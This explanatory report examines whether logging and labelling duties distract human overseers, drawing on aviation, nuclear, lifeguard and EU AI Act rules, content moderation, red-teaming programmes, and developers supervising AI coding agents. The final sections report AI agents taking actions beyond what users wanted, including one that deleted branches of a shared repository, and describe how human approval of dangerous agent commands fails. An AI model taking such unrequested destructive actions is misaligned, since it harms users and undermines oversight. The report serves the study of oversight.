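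The code includes no evidence that separating the jobs prevents collisions. Such evidence would be hard to get now, because the convention covers nearly all the world's merchant shipping, so few ships are left for comparison.

### Paycards below 10,000 feet

The US Federal Aviation Administration introduced what pilots call the sterile cockpit rule in 1981. During critical phases of flight, airlines may not require flight crews to perform duties that aren't needed to operate the aircraft safely, and crews may not perform them. Critical phases are taxiing, takeoff, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. The rule's examples of forbidden duties include calls to order galley supplies and "filling out company payroll and related records". These examples are still in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Flight crewmember duties*, as of August 2026.

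This rule restricts any form that isn't needed for the flight's safety, even if it takes only five seconds to fill in, so nobody has to measure how much the form distracts the pilots. The rule doesn't name anyone else to fill in the payroll records. Pilots can do it themselves at cruising height or after landing, so the rule is more about timing than staffing.

The FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers Not Required* (1981) sets out the case for the rule. Officials reviewed 475 reports from July 1976 to March 1980 in which distraction seemed to explain an error. Of these, 209 involved altitude alerts and 91 involved equipment malfunctions. The officials also looked at reports of paperwork problems, but they didn't include paperwork as a category in the count or say how many such reports there were. We can tell from the figures that distraction was common, but not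 how often paperwork caused it.

The accidents the FAA cited are also weaker evidence than they first appear. One was an airliner's mid-air collision near San Diego in 1978. The crew had been chatting beforehand, but investigators concluded that the conversation did not cause the collision and only illustrated the danger of such talk during a descent. The other was an Eastern Airlines crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, where cockpit discipline had also broken down.

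Several airlines and other commenters wanted to leave the matter to company policy. The FAA replied that it had already encouraged voluntary restraint, that hundreds of reports of distraction had come in anyway, and that it couldn't enforce company policies. This is a reasonable argument for a binding rule, but it doesn't show how well such a rule works. Comparing the number of reports before and after 1981 wouldn't show that either, because the number also depends on how willing pilots are to file them.

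Another commenter objected that conversation can keep a crew alert, much as the general knowledge questions helped drivers on a dull road. The FAA thought the objection had "considerable merit". Its original proposal had covered every part of a flight except cruise, but the final rule also exempted climbs and descents above 10,000 feet, partly for this reason. Short-haul airlines had also complained that some of their flights had almost no cruise phase. The final rule limits extra tasks when pilots are busiest and allows them when boredom is the greater danger, which fits the experimental evidence fairly well.

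A stricter rule covers the personal use of phones and laptops. To comply with a new law, the FAA (2014) banned it at a pilot's station for the whole flight. At cruising altitude, a pilot may therefore fill in a company paycard but not send a private message. Both take the pilot's eyes off the instruments, so distraction alone can't explain the difference.

### The shift supervisor after Three Mile Island

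In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A task force at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the most important lesson was the need for more reliable operations. Its recommendations included defining more clearly who was in command of the control room.

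Under the resulting requirement, each utility had to review its shift supervisors' administrative duties and delegate any that detracted from managing the plant safely, or were subordinate to it. These duties had to go to staff who weren't on duty in the control room. The NRC (1979) asked operating plants to start on the task force's recommendations as soon as possible. It then included the requirement, as item I.A.1.2, in its *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980). According to the NRC's *Task I.A*, these staffing measures were meant to help shift crews operate the plant safely, given the demands of complex emergencies.

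Unlike the lookout and cockpit rules, this one specifies who should take over the work. But it didn't end record-keeping in the control room. The same task force wanted the outgoing and incoming people in command to complete and sign a checklist at each shift change. That seems sensible, since the checklist helps the incoming person understand the state of the plant, and two people are present while they fill it in.

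A procedure from the San Onofre plant in California shows how one utility applied the requirement. The Nuclear Generation Site Operations Division's *Shift Superintendent's Authority, Responsibilities & Duties* (1985) barred superintendents from special assignments while on shift but required them to keep a log and review other people's logs at the end of the shift. They were also supposed to document any decision about an abnormal situation that the procedures didn't cover, including the advice they received and why they took or rejected it. They could also approve time cards, apparently during the shift, whereas an airline can't ask its pilots to do similar paperwork on approach.

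Handling time cards was probably less dangerous at San Onofre than it would be in a cockpit, because the superintendent normally delegated command of the control room to another supervisor, who had to stay there. An employer that copied the superintendent's duties without including the second supervisor would lose that protection.

Other duties returned at some plants. The NRC's *Issue 175* describes a 1991 notice that found some utilities had given operations staff extra jobs in fire brigades and security response. NEI's *EB 17-12*, a bulletin from the US nuclear industry's trade association, says that administrative duties often leave supervisors less available to coach staff in the field. The bulletin covers first-line supervisors in general, so it doesn't show that plants were breaking the rule on shift supervisors. But both documents suggest that employers need to recheck what their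 overseers actually do, since new duties can accumulate after a review.

### Lifeguards who also test the water

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes the Model Aquatic Health Code as a template for state and local rules on swimming pools. Under the code, pool operators may not give lifeguards who are watching swimmers other tasks that intrude on that work. Lifeguards must also switch to another activity or take a break after at most an hour of continuous watching.

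Someone still has to test the water and record the chlorine level. Lifeguards can do this after a colleague has taken over the chair, so a pool can separate the two jobs with a rota instead of hiring a clerk. This may be the easiest arrangement to copy in an office where several people supervise AI systems. They could take turns watching the systems and write up events between turns, provided the systems had saved enough detail.

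The one-hour limit seems long, since the vigilance decrement usually sets in much sooner. It is harder to judge whether the ban on other tasks saves lives. The code has no legal force until a state or local authority adopts it, so researchers could in principle compare places that have adopted it with places that haven't. But deaths in pools with lifeguards are rare, so the comparison would need a very large number of pools.

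### Would these rules allow a test driver to tag events?

Suppose a test car brakes hard in traffic and the driver is supposed to tag the cause with one touch. If the cockpit rule applied, the company probably couldn't require the tag until the car had parked. The rule allows only duties needed for the safe operation of the aircraft, and this drive would be just as safe without the tag, even if the tag helped engineers make future cars safer.

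The lookout and lifeguard rules would be more open to dispute, because they depend on whether a task interferes with watching or intrudes on it. The company could claim that one touch does neither, and a regulator would have little evidence against this. The nuclear rule would probably require someone else to do the tagging, since tagging is clearly subordinate to safe driving. Uber's original two-person crew would have satisfied all four rules.

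The cockpit rule looks like the best model for data collection duties, because an employer can apply it without first measuring the harm. But it relies on a clear boundary between critical phases and the rest of the flight. Pilots can check an altimeter to see when the aircraft has passed 10,000 feet. Some automated systems lack such a boundary, because a car in a city can meet a pedestrian at any moment and an AI agent may delete a file during routine work. For these systems, the whole watch might have to count as critical, and all recording that needs a person would have to wait until the end.

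### Machine, company and overseer in the AI Act

The logging and oversight articles of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control a water supply. They don't cover every overseer whose work raises this problem. Self-driving cars fall mainly under separate vehicle legislation. Social media filters aren't on the Act's high-risk list, although another EU law requires platforms to explain why they remove content.

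The EU AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it at work. In 2026, the EU postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes on the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

| Duty | Who has to meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
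| Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it (Article 14) | Provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73) | Provider | August 2026 |

Article 73 is in a later chapter than the postponed requirements, so its original start date appears unchanged. It's less clear how much effect it can have yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems don't apply until 2027 or later.

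Under Article 12 of the Act, the system does the basic recording automatically, which takes none of the overseer's attention. The log shows what the system did, but not whether the overseer thought it was right, which an employer may also want to know. The Act neither requires overseers to label events nor prevents employers from asking them to.

None of the duties in the table falls on the overseer personally. Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, including spotting anomalies, staying aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, overriding its output and stopping it. The provider must make this possible, and the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In practice, the deployer will usually meet its duty to monitor the system by telling the overseer to do it.

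Incident reporting could interrupt an overseer's monitoring. Article 26 requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. If the overseer also makes those calls, they may have to stop watching while the system is still misbehaving. Since the duty belongs to the deployer, it could give the calls to someone else. The provider's own report leaves plenty of time for deferred recording, because the deadline is normally up to 15 days, or 10 if someone has died and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

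### Can one person still be given both jobs?

None of these four articles explicitly stops an employer from giving one person both jobs. Suppose a water company asks an overseer both to watch an AI system that controls pipe pressure and to rate each of the system's decisions. Article 26 leaves the company free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A regulator could argue that the rating duty makes effective oversight impossible, or that the overseer lacks the necessary support, but it would have to show that the rating impaired the watching, much as it would under the lookout rule.

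The Act does require a second person in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The system's log must also identify the people who checked the match. The second check guards against one person's mistake, but either checker could still have to fill in records as well.

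A provider could set a stricter rule than the Act does, because deployers must follow its instructions for use, and those instructions must describe the oversight measures. If the instructions said that nobody may label or log while supervising the system, the provider's customers would have to follow something close to the lookout rule. The provider may not want this, because the Act also requires it to collect data on how its system performs after sale, and the customers' overseers are a convenient source.

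## What does labelling do to content reviewers and red-teamers?

When a social media platform's filters flag a post, the content reviewer who checks it usually has to label it and decide what happens to it. The post waits in a queue until the reviewer gets to it, whereas a test driver has to respond to the road in real time. Labelling can still do harm, because it takes time from other posts and may influence the reviewer's decision.

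### One post in the queue

Suppose a filter flags a 40-second video of a man shouting at his neighbour. The reviewer watches it, decides that it contains a threat and removes it. The reviewer then has to choose which policy it breaks, which could be violence, harassment or hate speech, and record the language, the target of the threat and whether a weapon is visible. The platform collects these last three details for its statistics or to train a better filter, and they don't affect whether the video comes down.

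Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *IPS*, describe reviewers at TikTok following a decision tree of narrow questions that ends in a verdict of normal or guilty. To judge whether a film clip is unoriginal, for example, they check whether it contains copyrighted material and whether the user has made meaningful edits. A clip with substantial commentary or humour may pass. Their answers to these questions become side labels, which engineers can use to train AI models. Some questions are optional, and reviewers don't always follow the tree strictly.

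Answering such questions may help reviewers, since the tree is meant to produce consistent verdicts on complex cases. Checking for edits draws their attention to something relevant to the verdict. A field the reviewer fills in after deciding is less useful, though it might occasionally make a careful reviewer look again.

The time labelling takes is easier to estimate. If watching and deciding take 30 seconds and filling in the label fields takes another 10, a reviewer gets through 540 posts in six hours instead of 720. If one flagged post in 20 is harmful, nine more harmful posts are still waiting for review at the end of the shift, and they may stay online for longer. The delay is more dangerous with a live stream, which continues while the reviewer chooses a label.

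Labelling could also cause reviewers to overlook harm if they are short of time. Platforms often measure review time. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), defines this as the time taken to review and decide on each piece of content. A reviewer who has a target of 30 seconds and needs 10 for the form might stop watching a video after 20. This is a guess about how reviewers respond, but missed harm would be a bigger problem than the delay.

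### When the label counts as much as the decision

Platforms check reviewers' work by having someone else review a sample of their decisions. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* classifies removing a harmless post, leaving up a harmful one and acting under the wrong policy as separate types of error. A score that adds them up can favour a reviewer who makes fewer but more serious errors.

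Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 posts, of which 50 are harmful, and neither removes a harmless post. The first leaves up 10 harmful posts but always chooses the right policy. The second leaves up only two but chooses the wrong policy for 15 of the 48 removed. If the platform counts a wrong policy as an error, the first reviewer makes 10 errors and scores 99.0 percent, while the second makes 17 and scores 98.3 percent. If it counts only decisions to remove posts or leave them up, the first still scores 99.0 percent, but the second scores 99.8 percent.

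Forms can also give reviewers a reason to leave doubtful posts alone. In the review form described in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on testing image filters, people choose a category only for images they mark as unsafe. Marking an image as safe therefore takes less work and avoids the risk of choosing the wrong category. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites survey research in which people gave incorrect answers so that they would be asked fewer questions. Reviewers might do something similar, which would look like a stricter criterion (c) for removing posts, although survey respondents have no supervisor checking their answers.

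It's hard to tell how common these incentives are, because platforms seldom publish their scoring formulas. According to Liu and colleagues, TikTok formally checks only the final verdict, because it lacks the resources to check the side labels too. This should keep reviewers focused on the verdict, but it makes the side labels less reliable. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says that Meta regularly audits a sample of decisions and also uses these audits to find gaps in its policies.

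Appeals and random samples are poor at finding harmful posts that reviewers missed. Users mostly appeal when a platform has removed something, so appeals mainly reveal wrongful removals. Random samples contain few harmful posts. In the example above, a sample of 100 decisions by the first reviewer would contain about five harmful posts, one of which the reviewer had missed. TSPA also describes sending posts with known answers through the normal queue, a form of planted test event. This works only if reviewers can't tell them from ordinary posts.

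### Explaining a removal to the user

The EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms a legal reason to record the policy behind a removal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under Article 17, hosting services must give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content. Online platforms must also send these statements to a public database. The duty to give reasons applies to removing a post, disabling access to it and demoting it, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

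According to the unofficial guide *Article 17*, a statement must include the action the platform took, the facts it relied on and whether it used automation. It must also identify the law or platform rule behind the decision. Software can fill in much of this, because the system already records the action and how the post reached the queue. The reviewer mainly has to supply the rule and any facts that aren't obvious from the post.

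The law justifies asking reviewers which policy a post broke, but gives much less support to the extra fields for statistics or training. It also makes choosing the wrong policy a more serious error, because a user who gets the wrong reason will find it harder to appeal. But a platform doesn't have to write a statement when it leaves a post up, so the public database can contain millions of removals without showing how much harmful content reviewers missed.

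### The same tweets in five layouts

Several experiments have tested whether the design of a form changes people's answers. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people online in late 2022 to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets. Each tweet got labels from three people in each layout.

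| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

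People using the single screen applied both labels least often. They labelled 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5 percent among people who checked the whole set for hate speech first. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common design, because it needs fewer clicks.

They suggest that people may have ticked the first label that seemed good enough and moved on, or that seeing the labels side by side may have made them think too much about the difference between hateful and offensive. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the hate speech button always came first on the single screen. People also applied a given label less often in their second pass through the tweets than other people did in their first, possibly because of fatigue or boredom.

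In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarise, a single screen didn't always produce fewer flags. People labelled 41.3 percent of tweets as hate speech when both labels were on one screen, 46.6 percent when hate speech came first on separate screens and 39.3 percent when it came second. They labelled tweets as offensive more often on the single screen than in either separate-screen layout. Layout and order influenced the answers in both experiments.

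Neither experiment shows how many harmful posts people missed. Kern and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with, because people reasonably disagree about what counts as hate speech. If 33.5 percent of the tweets really were hateful, people using the single screen missed at least a fifth of them, but if only 26.8 percent were, the other layouts produced false alarms. AI models trained on the single-screen labels were slightly worse than models trained on the other labels at recognising offensive language, but not at recognising hate speech, so their performance doesn't show which labels were more accurate.

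No study seems to isolate the effect of labelling on how much harm reviewers or red-teamers miss. Such a study would have to include people who make decisions without labelling, but everyone in the layout experiments labelled. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why people label offensive language differently, lists the annotation environment and the order of items among the effects it leaves out.

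### Speed, effort and what people are asked to think about

People label faster with practice, but their speed isn't a good guide to the quality of their work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Agreement stayed stable during the largest increase in speed and dropped most sharply later, when speed had already levelled off. All three also tended to give the same label to longer runs of tweets as the work went on. This could reflect inattention, though similar tweets might have come in clusters.

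Better software can reduce the effort. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people found labelling conversations less mentally demanding with a purpose-built tool than with a spreadsheet, though they still began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces* (2024) compares three designs for disaster-response labelling and finds no significant overall difference in speed, although some pairs of designs differed.

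Additional questions can also lead people to rate harm higher. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people had to draw on their own experience while labelling and 44 did not. The first group rated harm at 3.12 on average, against 2.78 for the second. The first group's median session was longer, at 51.4 minutes against 43.8, but they spent no more time on each item, so the extra time probably went on the questions about their experience. There was no correct answer here either, so the higher ratings could reflect better recognition of harm or a greater readiness to report it.

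### Reviewers who also make training data

Many people already combine reviewing with other labelling work. *AURA* (2024) describes interviews with 22 people who work with harmful content. Sixteen moderated content, 16 labelled data and seven did red-teaming. Only eight did just one of these jobs, so 11 must have done two and three must have done all three. The researchers looked for a varied group, so the overlap may be smaller in the industry as a whole. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) describes moderators whose work trained AI and who never learned its purpose.

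Reviewers can produce training data without labelling each post during review. In the moderation system described in *Case as Judge* (2026), 20 senior moderators labelled a starting set of cases over five rounds. Others checked a random 10 percent of the labels without seeing the earlier answers, and a batch passed only if more than 95 percent of the answers matched. Moderators later audit samples of logged cases before adding them to the library. When a policy changes, a search finds the cases it might affect, and moderators update those labels. Because the recording is deferred, it doesn't have to slow down decisions about new posts. The paper doesn't compare moderators' accuracy under this arrangement with their accuracy when labelling during review.

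Some of the labels may not have to come from people. Liu and colleagues had a general-purpose AI model produce the side labels that TikTok's reviewers normally provide. It agreed with the reviewers only 75 percent of the time, but filters trained on its labels performed about as well as those trained on the reviewers' labels. With 90,000 training examples, the filter scored 66.8 on a combined measure of missed and false detections (F1) with the AI's side labels, 66.3 with the reviewers' and 65.7 with none. The AI model was much worse at giving the final verdict, with an accuracy of 57.6 percent. At least for that task, it made more sense to have people give the verdicts and AI produce the side labels.

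*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a language model that labels posts to estimate how much rule-breaking content a platform contains. Its accuracy was within about 3.2 percent of human reviewers'. Policy experts still label a reference set to test the model against, but reviewers don't have to record statistics for every post.

AI is also taking over the decisions. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that Meta was using AI for half of its content review by June. According to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta said in November that its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Employees complained that the systems missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and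 that some teams had lost half of their staff. If the remaining reviewers get mostly difficult posts, the labels will also be harder to choose. Engineers will probably want those posts labelled in the most detail, because those are the ones their systems get wrong.

### Searching instead of watching

Red-teamers provoke failures rather than watch for them, and the model is idle while they write a note. Documentation therefore mainly reduces how much they explore.

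How much the time spent on reporting matters depends on the length of the exercise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people, and found time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. Three ten-minute reports would fill the shortest session but hardly affect the longest.

A form can also change what red-teamers look for. Those who have to put every finding in a category may stick to behaviour that fits one, particularly if their employer counts completed forms. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that an ordinary chat window allows more exploration, while a labelling interface directs people to specific tasks and produces more structured data. The paper also describes how red-teamers testing GPT-4o's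 speech features unexpectedly found that the model would sometimes unintentionally imitate the user's voice, a discovery that a strict form might have discouraged.

Stopping to write may also make it harder to return to a promising idea, as in the experiments on interrupted tasks. But the conversation stays on the screen as a reminder, and saved transcripts remove most of the memory load. The interruption probably disrupts a red-teamer less than it would someone supervising a moving robot.

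### What red-teamers have to write down

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large programme at the AI company Anthropic, in which 324 people made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from a language model. Before each attempt, the red-teamers wrote a short description of their plan. The model gave two replies at every turn, and they chose the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their success from 0 to 4. Reviewers later tagged a sample of 1,000 conversations by topic.

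Red-teamers labelled data by choosing between two replies, and Anthropic used their choices to train its models. The task also helped the red-teamers, because two replies gave them two chances per turn to find a failure. The written plan may have helped too, since Ganguli and colleagues used it to encourage people to stick to one topic. The researchers kept the other instructions loose so that people would be creative.

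Google's STAR method (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gives red-teamers much more detailed instructions. Each red-teamer gets a rule to try to make the model break and up to four other requirements, such as the situation to imitate or the demographic group to target. The red-teamer then notes whether the model broke that rule or any other, and which groups came up in the conversation. Two other people rate the conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. If their ratings differ by at least two points, a third person weighs their explanations and adds another rating.

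| Programme | Before or during the attempt | After the attempt | Work for other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | A short plan, then the more harmful of two replies at each turn | A success rating | Topic tags for a sample |
| Weidinger and colleagues | A chosen topic | Rules broken and groups mentioned | Ratings with reasons, and arbitration |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Depends on the interface | The conversation, its category, a risk level and notes on the judgment | Deciding whether it breaks a policy |

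Practice still varied widely by 2026. Feffer and colleagues found reporting requirements ranging from free-form notes to compulsory templates. Some exercises had one person who only wrote prompts, while others had separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting. The instructions they cite from a 2025 exercise, which they attribute to the UK's AI Security Institute, divide a risk area into subcategories. Some recent reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions, so readers can't tell how much documentation the red-teamers had to do.

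### Are the records worth the time?

In STAR, participants spent 1,614 hours red-teaming and 1,622 hours annotating 8,360 conversations, or about 11.6 minutes per conversation for each task. Each conversation had at least two annotators, so one annotation took less than six minutes on average. If red-teamers had annotated their own conversations at that speed, they would have completed about a third fewer in the same time. They might have been faster, though, because they wouldn't have had to read the conversation first.

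STAR separated red-teaming from annotation without needing two workforces. Of the 313 participants, 198 did both, but nobody worked on the same conversation twice. Participants did the two tasks at different times, so labelling couldn't interrupt red-teaming.

A red-teamer's own verdict is a weak basis for measuring how harmful a model is, and a label from someone else is probably also more useful. When reviewers in Ganguli and colleagues' study rated a sample of attempts, their agreement with the original red-teamers was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. In STAR, annotators found a breach of the hate speech rule in 50 percent of conversations that targeted their own demographic group and 41 percent of those that targeted another group.

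Good records let engineers rerun a prompt after changing the model to check whether they have fixed the problem. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI used red-teamers' prompts as the starting point for automatic tests of its image generator DALL-E 3. The system can save the prompts, replies and model version without the red-teamer's help, but it can't record why the red-teamer tried something or thought the result mattered. Asking for a sentence or two about this seems worth the interruption, while an annotator can usually add categories and severity ratings later.

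Besides producing better records, structured instructions may improve coverage. Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR's conversations with those from Anthropic's programme and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Those two gave looser instructions but didn't achieve broader coverage, because people tended to cluster around certain topics anyway. STAR's participants concentrated on the topics they were assigned. However, the programmes used different models and participants, so this wasn't a controlled test. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that detailed instructions add to mental load and may stop experts from fully using their expertise.

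Fixed categories leave gaps too. Ganguli and colleagues gave reviewers 20 topic tags, and "Other" was a common choice. Their staff had also found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the released data. Even a large exercise can therefore miss things, though its labelling tasks may not have been the cause.

In the most careful experiment on instructions, Feffer and colleagues created 45 versions of red-teaming instructions and had an AI model, rather than people, carry out 22,500 attacks with them. Instructions that named a risk very broadly or very precisely worked better than those in between. Examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. A detailed labelling scheme relies on such definitions, so it might have a similar effect on people. But all the versions came from five original templates, which differed in other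 ways. The reporting requirements were also the same throughout, so the experiment can't measure the burden of documentation.

### Strain on red-teamers

Red-teamers have to imagine how a malicious person would use a model, and they help create the disturbing material they then document. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this work can be distressing in a different way from reviewing content that already exists. They cite research in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They also describe a virtual-reality experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real.

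Not everyone has this experience. Participants in Anthropic's 2022 programme generally enjoyed the work and reported few negative emotions. This may be partly because they could choose topics they were comfortable with, and people who found the work upsetting may have stopped early. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects, so it's unclear how common serious distress is.

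Documentation could add to the strain, because a red-teamer who has to rate the severity of a disturbing reply must read it again and think about the harm it could do. Pendse and colleagues count documenting harm as one of the job's demands, but they don't compare people who document with people who don't. Tired or distressed red-teamers may also explore less, and Ahmad and colleagues list lower productivity among the possible effects of the work.

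Giving the labelling to someone else would spare the red-teamer, but it would expose more people to the material. In STAR, at least two annotators read each conversation after the red-teamer finished. Ganguli and colleagues showed their reviewers a preview of the harmful text and let them skip a conversation before opening it. An employer who separates the jobs could do the same for annotators, although the most disturbing conversations might then go unlabelled.

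## What do logging, rating and reporting do to people who supervise AI agents?

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, and a supervisor who checked them all would save little time by using it, so supervisors have to choose what to check. A logging or rating duty could make them choose badly, but nobody seems to have compared supervisors of agents who have such a duty with those who don't. The studies from 2026 mostly measure two other burdens, frequent approval requests and work that is hard to check. An employer could easily mistake the effects of either for the effects of logging or rating.

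### A session with a coding agent

Most of this research concerns software developers. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add refunds to an online shop's billing program. The developer first sets limits, such as forbidding the agent to touch the customer database, and then corrects the agent's proposed plan. The agent reads files, edits code and runs tests. When it needs to do something outside its limits, such as downloading a package, it stops and asks for permission. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve such an action once or allow that type of action for the whole session, according to *Running Codex safely*. At the end, the developer reads the changed code, tries it out and decides whether to keep it.

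Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. They describe four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. The developers rarely monitored agents live, perhaps because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. A year after those interviews, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Neither team observed developers at work, so it's hard to say how much live monitoring happens.

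An employer could require the developer in this session to give a reason for each refusal, rate the agent at the end, write a note about any incident, or label transcripts that a filter has flagged. Anthropic already keeps an internal log of incidents, according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In one of them, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. The company also built a test set of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, taken from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. But only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that they logged or audited what their agents did.

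The risk from a recording duty depends partly on whether the agent is waiting. An agent that has asked for permission does nothing until it gets an answer, so a developer can write a reason without missing anything that agent does. Other agents keep working, though. If a developer supervises five agents that each ask for permission every ten minutes, and each answer needs a 20-second explanation, the explanations take up ten minutes of every hour, while up to four other agents run unwatched. An incident note may be more dangerous, because the developer might have to stop the agent or undo the damage before writing anything.

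### Three reasons for approving a dangerous command

Suppose the developer approves a command that deletes a folder of customer invoices. It might be the sixtieth request of the day, and the developer may have stopped reading them. The developer might also have read the command carefully without realising what it would delete, or approved it quickly to get back to finishing a note about an earlier refusal.

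The system would record the same approval in all three cases, but the remedies differ. In the first, the developer had too many approval requests and stopped reading them, so fewer requests would help. In the second, the request was too difficult to check and the developer misunderstood the command, so a preview of the files it would delete would help. Moving the note to the end of the session would help only in the third case, where writing it for data collection distracted the developer.

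These burdens can add to each other. A developer who has to write a note after each refusal has less time for the next request, which takes longer to read if it is hard to understand. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives both fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons why Codex users approve commands they don't fully understand.

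### Approval requests

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve nearly everything it asks for. Anthropic first put the share at 93 percent and later at 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have interrupted the user with an approval request. A separate AI reviewer, which can't get bored, approved 713 of the 720. An attentive person might therefore approve about as many requests as someone who never reads them.

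Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6 percent of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

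That decline looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach fifty requests, that would lower the late figure. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't separate lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion for refusing. The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than in their own code. Even so, 17 percent is very low to start with, and neither fatigue nor a data collection duty explains why people missed so many dangerous commands early on.

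The testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the automatic check had let through, so adding their decisions to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Fewer approval requests don't always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

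The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who made rules blocked only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60 percent among people who were asked to approve each action. People who made rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. People can therefore still make poor decisions when they get fewer requests, but Yan compared whole systems that differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that fewer requests made people less careful.

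Developers say they want fewer but better-timed requests. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 developers, of whom 11 preferred an agent to check in at important milestones and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. They also cite a study of 48 people in which 81 percent preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. Both findings are about preferences, and people might prefer an arrangement that makes them miss more problems.

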